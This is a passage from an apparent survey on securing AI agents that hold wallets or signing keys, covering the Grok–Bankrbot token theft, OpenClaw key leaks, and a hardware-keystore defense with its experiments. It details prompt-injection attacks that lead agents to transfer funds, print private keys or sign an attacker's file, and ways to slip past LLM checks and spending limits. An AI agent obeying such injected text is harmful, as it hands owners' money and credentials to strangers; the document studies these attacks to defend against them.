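Bankr recognized this danger in its *Twitter Agent Skill*, an undated set of instructions for people who run their own AI agents on X. The *Skill* says that an agent must not post a draft that tags @bankrbot, contains a wallet address, or includes a phrase such as "send 100 USDC" (a digital dollar) until a person has approved that specific draft. The agent sends these drafts to its owner over Telegram for approval. Grok's reply, as reported, would have broken the rule on tagging @bankrbot and probably the others. But the rules only restrain agents whose operators install them, and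 xAI had no particular reason to do so.

The receiving agent is a better place for the check, since it is the one that can spend the money. Under the rule from Willison and Bista, a model that processes someone's text should keep only that person's privileges. A reply that Grok writes for a stranger would then carry only the stranger's authority, which did not include spending from Grok's wallet. Bankrbot could get some of the information it needs to apply this rule, since the sample code in Bankr's instructions already retrieves the account each post replies to and the conversation it belongs to.

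The first difficulty is that a person may reply to a stranger and tell Bankrbot to send that stranger ten dollars. Such an order is genuine, and Bankr's business depends on obeying it, so Bankrbot would have to tell automated accounts from human ones, perhaps by the label that X requires automated accounts to display. The second is that an agent may pick up a hostile instruction from a web page and post it hours later, and the conversation on X would then show no stranger. For a chatbot that reads whatever the public sends it, refusing all payment orders is the simpler policy.

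### The safeguard that disappeared

Bankr had previously applied that policy to Grok. 0xDeployer said that an earlier version of the agent contained a hardcoded block on Grok's replies, meant to stop one language model from passing injected instructions to another. Bankr then rewrote the agent and did not carry the block over. After the theft, it added a stronger block.

The block was part of the agent's code, so it disappeared when Bankr replaced the code, while the wallet and its money remained. A limit attached to the wallet and enforced wherever the signature is made could have survived the rewrite. An automated test that sends Bankrbot a payment order from Grok's account and fails if any money moves could also have survived. Programmers routinely write such tests after fixing a bug, so that a later change does not bring it back.

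Even if Bankr had kept the block, it would have covered only one account. Any other chatbot that answers strangers on X and has a Bankr wallet would be open to the same attack.

### Which of Bankr's controls would have worked

Bankr also had settings that did not depend on recognizing Grok, although reports disagree about when they became available. CryptoSlate says 0xDeployer pointed owners to existing controls, including a switch that stops Bankrbot from acting on an account's X replies. BeInCrypto describes the same controls as newly rolled out. Bankr's *Safety & Access Control* covers restrictions on API keys, the passwords that outside programs use to send requests to Bankr. Bankr's *Protecting Your Account* adds limits on the wallet itself, but the page is undated, so those limits may not have existed on May 4.

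Bankr also uses a screening service from the security company Blockaid, which looks for malicious tokens, scam contracts and impersonations.

| Control | What it does | Effect on a transfer like that of May 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Switch for X replies | Stops Bankrbot from acting on the account's replies | Would have stopped it |
| Permitted recipients for the wallet | Allows transfers only to listed addresses | Would have stopped it, unless the attacker's address was on the list |
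| Wallet spending limits | Reject more than $500 per transaction or per 24 hours by default | Would have stopped it, since the transfer was 300 to 400 times the limit |
| Pause | Blocks all outgoing transactions | Would have stopped it, along with every legitimate payment |
| Read-only API key | Removes trading and transfer tools from sessions that use the key | None, because the order came through X |
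| IP allowlist for an API key | Accepts requests only from listed internet addresses | None, for the same reason |
| Recipient allowlist for an API key | Limits where that key can send money | None, for the same reason |
| Blockaid screening | Looks for malicious tokens and contracts | Probably none, because this was a plain transfer of a genuine token |

The API-key controls help a developer whose own program trades through Bankr, but they do not cover orders given in public posts. The wallet-level controls cover those orders too, because they apply to every route into the wallet. Like the limits on a scoped key, they restrict what the wallet can do no matter how persuasive the order is.

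However, someone has to turn most of these controls on. The pause and the list of permitted recipients are off by default, and Grok's wallet had no administrator to change that. When a wallet's supposed owner never requested it, the default settings are in practice its only protection. The $500 limit is therefore the most relevant control in the table. With that limit in force, an attacker repeating the trick every day would have needed most of a year to take what left the wallet in a single transaction on May 4.

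The limits must also be stored where chat messages cannot change them. According to HivemindOS, Bankr's agent remembers standing instructions from users' chats, such as never to ask for confirmation of trades under $50, and applies them in later conversations. If the agent accepted such instructions from Grok's posts, a stranger could have used Grok to remove a safeguard, just as one used it to move the money. Bankr puts its wallet limits on a separate security page of its website, which avoids this problem as long as the agent cannot edit the page's settings.

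According to the same documentation, Bankr now screens every transaction for prompt injection before it is signed. This may catch some attacks, but the order from Grok's account was reportedly a plain request to send tokens to an address, which Bankr's ordinary users write all the time.

### The breach of 14 wallets

On May 19 and 20, Bankr had a second incident. It reported that an attacker had gained access to 14 wallets, and it suspended transactions while it investigated. BeInCrypto's *Bankr Joins May Hack Wave With 14-Wallets Breached* reports that the company promised to reimburse the victims in full. AMBCrypto's *Bankr attack raises alarm after hackers access 14 crypto wallets* (2026) puts their total losses at $150,000.

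There are two competing explanations. One is from Yu Xian, the founder of the blockchain security company SlowMist, who thought the attacker had again manipulated the agents. In remarks quoted by AMBCrypto, Yu blamed social engineering that targeted the trust between Grok and Bankrbot and allowed unauthorized signing, and compared it to the earlier theft from Grok's wallet. Yu said only that it "seems like" a combination of exploits against the two agents.

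Bankr's advice to the victims points toward a flaw in how the keys were stored or protected. Bankr told them to stop using the affected wallets immediately, create new ones, and watch their devices. It said the attacker might have obtained the private key or the seed phrase, a list of words from which the key can be rebuilt. This advice makes sense after a key theft, but a new wallet would not protect anyone from an attacker who can steer Bankrbot.

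The number of victims is also some evidence against a simple repeat of May 4, because Grok's posts could control only Grok's wallet. To empty 14 other people's wallets through the agents, the attacker would have needed to make Bankrbot act for the wrong customer or get each victim's account to post an order. Stolen keys or a flaw in the wallet system would explain the pattern more easily, though Bankr's warning may have been only a precaution.

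Bankr does not appear to have published a post-mortem that settles how the theft happened, but it could probably tell from its own records. Bankrbot's logs should contain an order for each stolen payment if someone manipulated the agent, whereas the blockchain should show transfers that Bankrbot never requested if someone copied the keys.

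## A hardware keystore that an AI agent can call

Bankr's 14 wallets lost money because someone either copied their keys or manipulated the agents that could use them. Hardware that signs internally and never releases a key can prevent key copying, but few agents have it. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of the field, describes secret handling in agent software as ad hoc, with no standard practice for protecting credentials.

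### How agents lose their keys

OpenClaw, the agent that the unauthorized Cline release installed, runs on its user's computer and connects to email and messaging accounts. It became popular in late January 2026. Soon afterward, according to Kaspersky's *Don't get pinched*, Matvey Kukuy, who runs the company Archestra.AI, sent an email containing a prompt injection to an inbox linked to OpenClaw and then asked the agent to check the mail. The agent handed over a private key from the computer it was running on.

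Sambrook and Sovio appear to mean this episode when they write that OpenClaw lost private keys to an email injection in under five minutes. That was a demonstration, but a theft followed in February. Hudson Rock, a company that tracks data-stealing malware, found that an ordinary infection had collected a victim's OpenClaw files. One of them, device.json, contained the device's private signing key in plain text. An attacker with that key could sign messages as the victim's device. The malware had no module for OpenClaw and took files and folders whose names looked promising.

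The demonstration and the theft call for different defenses. Kukuy needed the model to comply, and models have become better at refusing. Willison (2026) describes a challenge in which Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to extract a secret from an OpenClaw agent by email. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and had explicit instructions never to reveal credentials in response to an email. Nobody had succeeded after about 6,000 attempts. But a well-behaved model would not have protected the victim Hudson Rock described, because the malware read the file directly.

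Attackers have found other routes that bypass the model. OpenClaw versions before 2026.3.31 stored a signing key for the messaging protocol Nostr as plain text in a settings file, and a request for the settings could return the key unredacted, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-41385* (2026). OpenClaw also trusted any connection that seemed to come from its own computer, and Kaspersky explains that a badly configured proxy made outside connections look local. The security company Censys counted more than 21,000 installations exposed to the internet by January 31, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenClaw’s Rapid Rise Exposes Thousands of AI Agents to the Public Internet*.

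Other agents have the same weakness. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting agents to tools, and its popular setup guides often tell users to put passwords directly into configuration files. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* counts 24,008 distinct secrets in such files on public GitHub pages, 2,117 of them still valid. An attacker can also get an agent to look for secrets stored on a disk. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) lists a 2025 attack in which malicious versions of Nx, a software build tool, took 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines, partly by running the AI coding tools already installed there.

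Moving the key from a file to a software vault does not fully protect it. The vault stores the key encrypted, but the signing program needs the key itself, so the vault loads it into that program's memory. Sambrook and Sovio point out that a copy of the memory then reveals the key. In *CapSeal*, Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026) likewise consider an agent's secrets most at risk when they are used, because encryption in storage no longer protects them.

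### Signing without releasing the key

A hardware keystore avoids this exposure by making the signature inside the device. Programs usually communicate with such devices through PKCS #11, a standard programming interface that OASIS's *PKCS #11 Cryptographic Token Interface Usage Guide Version 3.2* (2025) explains. A signature takes four steps:

1. The device generates a key pair and releases only the public key.
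2. A program opens a session, normally with a PIN, and receives a handle, which is a number that refers to the signing key.
3. The program sends the device the handle and the payload.
4. The device signs the payload and returns the signature.

The handle is opaque, meaning it contains no part of the key and has no meaning outside the session. A prompt-injected agent could email the handle to an attacker without revealing anything useful. The *Cryptographic Token Interface Standard* also defines settings for each key, and a key marked as sensitive or non-extractable cannot leave the device in readable form. An owner can import an existing key under the same protection, but copies made before the import may still exist elsewhere. Sambrook and Sovio therefore give their strongest guarantee only to keys that the device generated.

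None of the four steps gives the device any information about why the program is requesting the signature. Adobe's attackers used this gap in 2012 to obtain signatures from a hardware module without obtaining its key. PKCS #11 has an option, off by default, to require the PIN for every signature. This adds a human check only if a person types the PIN each time, because software that stores the PIN would supply it for injected requests as well as genuine ones.

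Sambrook and Sovio worked on the problem at a Huawei hardware security laboratory in Helsinki and published their solution in August 2026. They made a hardware keystore available to agents as an MCP tool and built a set of checks between the agent and the device. They treat the agent as untrusted and assume that the operating system is sound.

### Five layers between a request and a signature

The agent in this system can list the available keys, read files, fetch web pages and request signatures on files, commits and emails. A second set of tools opens sessions, registers payloads and approves waiting requests. Only the operator's software can call these tools, and they do not appear in the agent's tool list.

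A signing request has to pass through five layers:

1. **Registration.** The operator registers the agent and the keystore in advance, along with the tools the agent may use. An unregistered agent cannot open a session.
2. **Session.** Each conversation gets its own encrypted token, which contains an expiry time, a maximum number of signatures and the user's exact request. The system records the request before the agent reads anything else, and the agent cannot change it afterwards.
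3. **Fixed rules.** Ordinary code checks that the agent may use this tool, that it has signatures left and that the payload matches any hash the operator registered. It also checks whether the session has taken in outside content.
4. **Language-model check.** A second model compares the requested action with the user's original request and approves it, blocks it or reports that it is unsure.
5. **Hardware.** The keystore signs and returns the signature.

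A request that passes the fixed rules still needs a person's approval if the session has taken in outside content, if the second model gives no clear verdict, or if the operator registered no payload in advance. If nobody answers in time, the request is refused.

Sambrook and Sovio illustrate the layers with a coding agent that has to sign a Git commit. Suppose first that the operator has reviewed a patch and wants the agent to apply it unchanged. The operator registers a hash of the expected content before the agent starts. If a hostile comment in the repository leads the agent to alter the patch, the hash no longer matches and the third layer rejects the request. If the agent applies the patch unchanged, it can sign the commit without interrupting anyone.

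If the operator asks the agent to find a bug and write the fix, the fix doesn't exist yet, so the third layer has no hash to compare the payload with. It can still enforce the list of tools and the number of signatures. The language-model check may block an obviously unrelated action. Anything it lets through goes to a person, who has to decide whether the code is what the operator wanted.

A Git commit includes the time of the commit and a reference to the previous commit, which nobody can know exactly in advance. Both versions of the prototype therefore sign only the state of the files and the commit message. Git's own tools would not accept that as a commit signature, and Sambrook and Sovio leave the conversion to whoever deploys the system.

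### Key theft and misuse in the main experiment

To test the layers, Sambrook and Sovio took the wording of their attacks from AgentDojo, a public benchmark for prompt injection. The injected text is written to look like an important message from the user, with a request to do something before the assigned task. They combined three contract-signing tasks with four attacker goals. Two goals were to get a different file signed instead of the contract, one was to get an extra file signed first, and one was to make the agent print the private key.

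The experimenters ran each of the 12 scenarios four times on each of three models (gpt-oss-120b, Qwen2.5-72B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash), for 144 attempts without the enforcement layers and another 144 with them. In the protected runs, the operator's software registered the contract's hash before the agent started.

| Attacker's goal | Location of the key in the unprotected runs | Successes without the layers | Successes with the layers |
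|---|---|---|---|
| Substitute another file | Keystore | 16 of 72 (22.2%) | 0 of 72 |
| Sign an extra file first | Keystore | 2 of 36 (5.6%) | 0 of 36 |
| Print the private key | Plain file | 8 of 36 (22.2%) | 0 of 36 |
| All goals | | 26 of 144 (18.1%) | 0 of 144 |

The second column matters because the overall 18.1% combines two different comparisons. For key theft, the unprotected agent could read an ordinary key file, while the protected agent had no such file to read. Those 36 attempts show the benefit of key isolation. For the other goals, the key was behind the keystore interface in both setups, and the experimenters switched off only the checks around it. With the checks off, attackers got a different file signed in 22.2% of attempts, and across both kinds of misuse they succeeded in 18 of 108, or about 17%. The fixed rules stopped these signatures, which key isolation alone had not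 prevented.

For the zero in the last row, Sambrook and Sovio give a 95% confidence interval with an upper bound of 2.6%. When an event never occurs in n trials, the formula they use (the Wilson interval) reduces to

upper bound = z² / (n + z²) = 3.84 / (144 + 3.84) ≈ 0.026,

where z is 1.96. The formula treats the trials as independent draws from one population, and these were repetitions of 12 scenarios. It is also an odd way to describe a hash comparison, which gives the same answer every time. The bound is best read as a check that the code worked as designed. It says little about an attack of a kind that the 12 scenarios did not include.

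The results without protection vary much more. Qwen signed substituted files in 11 of 24 attempts but never revealed the key, while DeepSeek signed a substitute in 1 of 24 and revealed the key in 6 of 12. Attacks on gpt-oss-120b succeeded 21.7% of the time on one company's hosting service and 14.6% on another's. An owner who tests a model against one type of attack therefore learns little about other types, or about the same model on another host.

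The 18.1% also depends on the choice of models. Attacks on a fourth model, Minimax-M27, succeeded only once in 48 attempts, and the experimenters left it out because its resistance would have hidden the effect of the layers. Including it would lower the unprotected rate to about 14%. Every run also used a system prompt that told the model to follow all instructions, which made the attacks easier.

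An attacker can also put instructions in a tool's description, which the model reads to learn what the tool does. Sambrook and Sovio wrote three such descriptions to redirect signatures to an attacker's file. Without the layers, gpt-oss and DeepSeek signed that file in 17 of 18 runs, while Qwen never did. With the contract's hash registered, none of the three models obtained a signature on the attacker's file. The rule checks the payload, so it applies equally whether the hostile instruction came from an email or a tool.

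### Registering the payload before the agent reads anything

To illustrate pre-commitment, suppose the contract is the text "hello", whose SHA-256 hash begins 2cf24dba in hexadecimal. The operator's software registers this hash as the only payload the session may sign. The agent then opens an inbox, where a stranger's email leads it to submit a file containing "Hello", with a capital H. That file's hash begins 185f8db3. Because the hashes differ, the request fails in less than a millisecond without reaching the keystore.

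In general, if c is the registered hash, the system signs a payload m only when

SHA-256(m) = c.

SHA-256 is designed to make it infeasible to find a second file with the same hash. In the security game from the first section, pre-commitment limits Q, the set of messages submitted to the signer, to one message that the owner had already chosen. An attacker who fully controls the agent can stop it from signing, or make it sign the right contract at the wrong time, but cannot get a signature on anything else.

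The tool for registering a hash is missing from the agent's list because, if the agent could register one after reading its email, the email's author could choose what it registered. The system also holds only one hash, which each new registration replaces. Sambrook and Sovio rejected a list of approved hashes because an old entry could let the agent sign an earlier document in place of the current one.

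Pre-commitment does not improve the operator's judgment. If someone slipped a bad clause into the contract before the operator registered it, the hash protects that clause too. The hash fixes the content but not which key signs it or how often, so the limits on tools and signatures are still needed.

The method fails for a request such as "process my inbox and sign anything that needs signing", because nobody has yet worked out which documents need signing and so there is no hash to register. The operator could have software hash every document in the inbox first, but a stranger can add a document by sending an email. Someone would still have to decide which documents deserve a signature, and the user wanted the agent to do that. *Kairos* (2026), which proposes a different enforcement system for agents, starts from the same difficulty that a user's intent can rarely be fully specified in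 advance.

Between these extremes, an operator may know some of the content. Sambrook and Sovio suggest fixing the amount and recipient of a payment before an agent reads the invoice. A company could do this if it had a purchase order to copy the figures from, but if the invoice were the only source of the amount, the agent would have to read the untrusted document to find out what to commit to.

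When no hash exists, the system asks a person to decide. The experimenters tested this rule with the poisoned tool descriptions and an attacker's file that had an innocuous name. Without the rule, the attack succeeded in 26 of 30 runs on gpt-oss and all 30 on DeepSeek. With it, none succeeded. However, nobody was there to answer the requests, and the system treated the lack of an answer as a refusal. The test therefore confirms that the software stops and waits, but gives no evidence about what a busy operator would have decided.

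### Comparing a request with the user's intent

The language-model check is meant to reduce how often the system has to ask a person. The second model receives the user's original request and a short description of the action: the tool, the key's handle, the file's name and size, the beginning of the payload's hash, and whether the session has taken in outside content. It never receives the document or any free text from the agent, so an attacker cannot simply write instructions to it. But the agent supplies the file name, so an attacker who steers the agent can influence that name.

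Sambrook and Sovio tested the check alone, without a registered hash or a person as a fallback. The user named a particular contract, and the attacker tried to get another file signed. When the other file had an unrelated name, the check blocked the request in all 60 trials. Without the check, the same attack had succeeded in 54 of 60. When the attacker's file had a name that could plausibly have belonged to the expected document, the check blocked none of the 60 requests, and the attack succeeded 44 times, compared with 45 times without the check.

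The check compared file names, which don't show what the files contain. The experimenters used a small model that runs on a single computer, and a more capable one might be more suspicious of small differences between names. But people often rename drafts, so a model that objected to every variation would block a lot of legitimate work. When the user's request didn't name a file, the check had even less information, and the attack success rate was 66.7% with the check and 63.3% without it.

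If the second model read the document, it would have better evidence, but an attacker who wrote the document could try to manipulate the model. *Kairos* uses a model that reads untrusted content to judge actions that its fixed policy cannot settle. Its designers accept that prompt injection can compromise this model, and they assume that it is benign but fallible. An operator who does not want to rely on the model can have *Kairos* refuse every action that the fixed policy cannot settle.

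Sambrook and Sovio take a similar position. They attribute all of the protection to the fixed rules and the hardware, but keep the language-model check because it stops clumsy substitutions before anyone has to look at them. This is a reasonable use of an unreliable filter as long as operators do not treat its approval as evidence that a request is safe. In the tests where nobody answered, the check had approved every attacker request that the system then held back.

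### Effects on ordinary work and speed

Refusing every request would also stop every attack, so the experimenters ran four legitimate signing tasks on each of the three models, with and without the layers. They report that all 20 attempted runs succeeded, but only ten of those had the layers switched on. The 20 exclude two email tasks that gpt-oss declined in both conditions, which the experimenters attribute to the model and not to the layers. By the same Wilson formula, ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate as low as 72%.

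In one of the four tasks, the agent had to find and sign documents in an inbox. A person would have had to approve the signing request, but the test software approved it automatically. The result shows that the system can resume after an approval. It does not measure the time or effort needed to get one from a person.

The delay for a single signature depends mainly on the device and on whether the second model runs:

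| | Software keystore | Physical TPM chip |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules only | About 10 milliseconds | About 350 milliseconds |
| Fixed rules and language-model check | About 1.07 seconds | About 1.41 seconds |

A TPM is a small security chip found in many computers. Sambrook and Sovio have in mind uses such as signing a contract or a commit, where a delay of a second or so hardly matters. Problems appear when many agents share one device. With 20 agents, the language-model check handled fewer than one request a second, and the average wait rose to almost 24 seconds. Even without that check, the TPM's average delay reached 31 seconds. Of 100 requests, 67 failed because their sessions expired before the chip finished. The requests failed safely, but a company would need faster hardware or fewer agents per key.

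### How far the results carry over

Most of the experiments used SoftHSM, a program that imitates a hardware keystore. OASIS explicitly allows the "device" behind PKCS #11 to be only software on a server, and the agent's side of the interface looks the same. The substitution hardly matters for misuse, because a hash comparison that runs before the request reaches the keystore gives the same result with either kind. It matters more for theft, because an emulator has to keep its keys on the ordinary computer, within reach of malware of the kind Hudson Rock found. The software tests also passed on a physical TPM, but the experimenters did not repeat the attacks there.

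The system's designers also chose the attacks used to test it, writing the attacker's goals and using one published template for the injected text. An outside team might have tried to bypass the rules instead of attacking them directly. To their credit, the designers report the attack that defeated their language-model check, and they have released their code and raw logs. They also describe two openings for attack that the main experiment did not cover.

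An agent may have a second path to the key. PKCS #11 is useful partly because ordinary tools already support it, and one line in the settings of OpenSSH, the standard program for secure remote logins, lets Git sign commits with a key in the device. That path goes straight to the keystore and skips all the other layers. If an agent can run commands on the same computer and the same key is available there, it can run "git commit" and get a signature without any rule checks. Sambrook and Sovio therefore insist on separate keys for people and agents, and on keeping this setting off any machine that an agent can control.

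Ganesan, who proposes a newer hardware-based design for agents' credentials, acknowledges that most desktop operating systems cannot prove to a device which program requested a signature. The design, which nobody has yet built in full, would trace each request back to a program that the key-holding service itself had started. But that check is also software, and an attacker with administrator rights could defeat it.

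The other opening is outside content in local files. When the agent fetches a web page, the system marks the session as exposed, and every later signature needs a person's approval. Reading a local file does not mark the session, on the grounds that the operator controls the folder. But the folder can contain a saved email or a downloaded invoice, and the inbox in the experiments was a local file. A stranger's text can therefore reach the agent without triggering the approval rule, unless the operator marks the session by hand. A registered hash would still prevent substitution, and in a session without one, the request would go to a person anyway.

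The prototype's records are also weaker than its rules, because they are kept in an ordinary application log that someone with access to the server could edit. Sambrook and Sovio recommend that real deployments add protection against tampering.

Jin and colleagues considered letting agents request signatures for SSH logins but decided against it because they thought the limits on such a signing oracle would be hard to enforce. In their system, a trusted program called the broker logs in to the remote machine itself, runs one of a few permitted commands, and returns only the output to the agent. This works better when the signature is needed only to log in. It doesn't help with signing a contract or a software release, where someone outside the system has to receive the signature itself.

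For those uses, an owner could much more simply put the key in hardware and have a person approve every signature. Sambrook and Sovio make this comparison themselves. Their system is clearly better when the operator can register the payload in advance, since it gives the same protection without interrupting anyone. Otherwise, a person must review every request that passes the language-model check, and an attacker who chooses file names carefully can get every request past that check. The prototype doesn't limit the number of these reviews, so an attacker could also send enough requests to wear the reviewer down.

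## Wallet keys limited by recipient, amount and time

An owner who cannot register an exact payment before an agent starts work can often still limit who may receive money, how much, and until when. A scoped key is one whose signatures take effect only within those limits. Wallet companies often call it a session key when it lasts for one task or a short period.

### How one agent wallet limits its keys

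Tempo is a blockchain for payments in stablecoins, which are tokens meant to hold the value of a currency such as the dollar. AI agents can operate its wallet from the command line and spend real money. Tempo's *Account Keychain Precompile* specifies the rules for the wallet's keys. These rules are part of the network's code, so an agent cannot skip them.

Each account has a root key, such as a passkey on the owner's phone, which has no spending limits. The owner uses it to authorize a second key for the agent:

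1. The agent's software generates a new key pair, called an access key.
2. The owner signs an authorization with the root key. It names the access key and lists its limits.
3. The agent signs its first transaction with the access key and attaches the authorization.
4. The network checks the owner's signature, stores the limits and checks the agent's signature.
5. The agent signs later transactions alone, and the network rejects any that exceed the limits.

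The owner can give the key an expiry time and a spending limit for each token. The limit can be a one-time total or an amount that renews every period. The owner can also list the contracts (programs stored on the blockchain) that the key may call, the functions it may use and, for ordinary token transfers, the recipients. In Tempo's example, an agent that uses a paid AI service has a key that works only with that service's contract and can spend up to $100 a month.

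Hidden text in a web page might lead the agent to request a higher limit. The network would reject the request, because only the root key or an admin key can change limits or authorize new keys. Admin keys have no spending limits or expiry, so an owner should not give one to an agent.

The spending limits cover only tokens that follow Tempo's own standard. They do not cover NFTs, so an agent holding a key with a $10 limit and no list of permitted calls could still give away a valuable NFT.

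### Limits at signing and limits at verification

Tempo enforces its limits at verification. A prompt-injected agent can sign a $5,000 payment with a key limited to $200, and the signature will match the key, but the network will not move the money. Circle, which issues the digital dollar USDC, enforces its limits before signing. Its service rejects agents' payment requests that exceed a cap or break an address rule. In the security game from the first section, a check at signing keeps the payload out of Q, the set of signed messages, while a check at verification allows it into Q but stops it from having any effect.

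| | Circle's agent wallet | Tempo's access key |
|---|---|---|
| Caps | Per transaction, day, week and month | One limit per token, either one-time or renewing |
| Limit if the owner sets none | 100 USDC per month | None |
| Who can change the limits | Someone who enters a code sent by email | Someone with the root key or an admin key |
| Payments covered | Those requested through Circle | Those signed with the access key |

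The last row matters most after a theft. Someone who steals a Tempo access key faces the same limits as the agent. Limits in a signing service apply only to requests that pass through it, so the service has to be the only way to move the money. A wallet can also give another address an allowance, which is permission to withdraw tokens later. Circle warns that the holder of an existing allowance can use it outside Circle without any of these checks.

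Checking at signing has advantages too, since a refused request leaves no signature for anyone to reuse. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) recommends evaluating limits before a signature exists, and *Signed, Valid, and Unauthorized* (2026) also favors refusing at that point. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) describes limits on a blockchain as easier to see and enforce, but potentially rigid, expensive and too public for institutions. It favors a mixture, with hard limits such as caps and approved recipients kept as close to the wallet as possible.

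Circle's emailed code is a weak point if the agent can read the inbox that receives it. Injected text could then lead the agent to request a higher limit and confirm the change itself. The owner should have the code sent to an inbox that the agent cannot read.

### How much a cap saves

Suppose a wallet holds $10,000, and its agent may spend at most $50 per payment and $200 per day. An attacker gains control of the agent's payments, and the owner notices after three days. The attacker can take at most

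3 × $200 = $600,

or 6% of the balance. With an unlimited key, one signature could have taken everything. The $50 cap does not reduce the total, but it forces the attacker to make at least 12 payments instead of three, which gives the owner more chances to notice.

The $600 figure depends on how the wallet counts days. Tempo starts the first period when the owner authorizes the key and renews the limit at fixed intervals after that. Suppose the limit renews at 9 a.m. and the attack runs from 8 a.m. on Monday to 8 a.m. on Thursday. Those 72 hours overlap four periods, so the attacker can take $800. If the limit applied to every rolling 24-hour span, the maximum would stay at $600. For a balance B, a cap C per period of length p, and a time T before the owner stops the attack, the largest possible loss is

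- min(B, C × ⌈T/p⌉) with a rolling limit
- min(B, C × (⌈T/p⌉ + 1)) with fixed periods,

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up.

Tempo accepts only one limit per token on each key, so the owner could not set the $50 cap as well as the $200 one. Tempo has a command-line option that caps a single payment, but here the agent types the command and so chooses the cap. Circle's wallet supports both caps.

If nobody notices the attack, an attacker taking $200 a day would empty the wallet in 50 days. A key that expires 30 days after authorization would limit the loss to $6,000, and a one-time limit would cap it at the total the owner chose. But Tempo lets a wallet have several access keys with independent limits, and these add up. An agent holding five keys, each with a $200 daily limit, could lose $1,000 a day.

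On Tempo, an owner who discovers an attack should revoke the key instead of lowering its limit, because any change to the limit resets the current period's allowance to the new figure. If the attacker has already spent the day's $200 and the owner lowers the limit to $100, the attacker can spend another $100 that day.

A lower cap also restricts the agent's ordinary work. With a $50 cap per payment, the agent cannot pay a $300 bill. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in agent commerce, calls this trade-off a design challenge. An attacker who uses up the allowance each morning can also stop the agent from paying anyone else.

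### Harmful payments inside the limits

A fake invoice for $45 passes both caps in the example. A list of permitted recipients would stop the payment unless the attacker's address was on it, but some recipients pass money on to others. Suppose the owner approves an online marketplace where anyone can register as a seller. The attacker lists a worthless item for $50 and plants text that leads the agent to buy it four times a day. Every payment goes to the approved marketplace, which then pays the attacker.

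A rule that named approved sellers would prevent this, but Tempo's key limits cannot express such a rule for a typical marketplace contract. The network can check recipients in only three token functions: a transfer, a transfer with a memo, and an approval that creates an allowance. If the agent buys by calling the marketplace's contract, the network can check which contract and function it called but not which seller it chose. Tempo's designers chose this narrow check over a general policy language. A signing service could check the seller, but it would have to parse every marketplace's order format.

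Spending limits also don't prevent harm that costs the wallet no money. Tempo's designers suggest, for example, a key that can only vote on how a blockchain project is run. Injected text could lead an agent with such a key to vote for an attacker's proposal, and a spending limit wouldn't block the vote.

### Agent frameworks without a check on values

Many agents make payments through ordinary business software, where the developer has to add any limits. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examines whether popular agent frameworks, the libraries that connect a model to its tools, provide a suitable check. Its "capability gates" control which tools an agent can use, a looser sense of "capability" than Hardy's. Authorization decides whether the agent may make a particular call with particular values.

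Mellafe Zuvic read the public source code of LangChain (with its companion LangGraph), LlamaIndex, and Stripe's Agent Toolkit. By default, none of the three had a fixed rule that checked the values in a call, such as the amount and destination, and blocked the call if the check failed. A tool might reject an account number in the wrong format, but it would accept a correctly formatted one that belonged to an attacker.

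Stripe's toolkit lets developers restrict an agent's actions and its API key's permissions. Within those restrictions, the public code passes on the amounts and customers that the model supplies. Stripe's servers may check more, and developers can add their own rules to any of the frameworks. The result therefore describes what developers get without extra work and does not show that every product built on these frameworks is unsafe.

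In a demonstration, LangChain ran a call that changed a merchant's payout account to the attacker's, using a mock payment system. Mellafe Zuvic wrote the call in advance, so the demonstration says nothing about how often models produce one. A separate test of 27 models addressed that question:

| Models | Average rate of attempted unauthorized actions |
|---|---|
| 12 cheaper models | 60.3% |
| 15 flagship models | 18.9% |

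Individual models varied widely around these averages, from GPT-4o mini, which attempted the action every time, to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which never did. In a related comparison, GLM-4.7's rate rose from 28.3% to 100% when the injected text was worded to present the action as a necessary step in the user's task. These figures are for attempts in a sandbox, and one researcher wrote all the attacks.

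Mellafe Zuvic's proposed remedy, ScopeGate, checks each call before the tool runs:

1. The operator's policy must list the tool.
2. Restricted values, such as the destination account, must be on an approved list.
3. The amount must be an ordinary number between zero and a ceiling.
4. If the policy requires protection against repeats, the call must come with a trusted idempotency key, a label that lets the system recognize a repeated request.
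5. ScopeGate denies everything else, including any call that causes an error in the check.

The policy must come from data that no model has written or influenced. Otherwise, text that corrupts the payment could also corrupt the list of approved accounts.

ScopeGate blocked all 48 prepared attempts to get around it. A model acting as the attacker then had 40 tries and received the reason for each refusal. It produced 29 unauthorized calls, and ScopeGate blocked them all. ScopeGate also allowed all ten legitimate calls in the main control test, though ten are too few to show that it rarely refuses legitimate calls.

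Persuasion is less effective against fixed rules, but the rules can still contain ordinary programming errors. The prepared attempts exposed one in an earlier version, which tested whether an amount was greater than the ceiling. That test always returns false for a special value called "not a number", so a call with that value as its amount went through.

As published, ScopeGate's procedure compares each amount with a ceiling but keeps no running total. It could enforce the $50 cap in the example but not the $200 daily limit.

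### Passing limited authority to another agent

An agent may delegate part of its job to a second agent, which then needs some of the first agent's authority. Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, examined whether common systems restrict the authority passed on, assuming that an attacker fully controls the model's output. LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen provided no built-in restriction. MCP's authorization rules tie a token to one server but do not reduce its powers when one agent delegates to another. Dantuluri and Sundi ran a test only on LangGraph and relied on code or specifications for the other systems.

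They also built a broker that issues a new token at each handover, which can never grant more permissions than the previous one. In 2,000 simulated handovers, a compromised second agent could reach an average of 1.5 actions. When both agents shared one unrestricted token, it could reach all 8,100 actions in the simulation. That gap depends on the size of the simulation, so it is less useful than the finding that an agent's reach under the broker depended on its task and did not grow with the system. Both researchers work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles.

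Dantuluri and Sundi report that the broker also blocks confused deputy attacks, which they define as attacks in which the agent is authorized to act but the user did not intend the action. However, a broker that checks only authority can block such an action only if narrowing has removed the permission for it. For example, if the second agent's task is to buy office supplies and its token covers the attacker's shop, the broker would still allow a purchase there.

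Tempo does not let an access key authorize another key. This stops agents from raising their own limits, but also makes smaller limits harder to delegate. For example, an agent with a $200 daily limit cannot create a $20 key for an assistant. The owner has to create that key, or the agent has to share its own key and the full $200 limit.

### Are capabilities enough?

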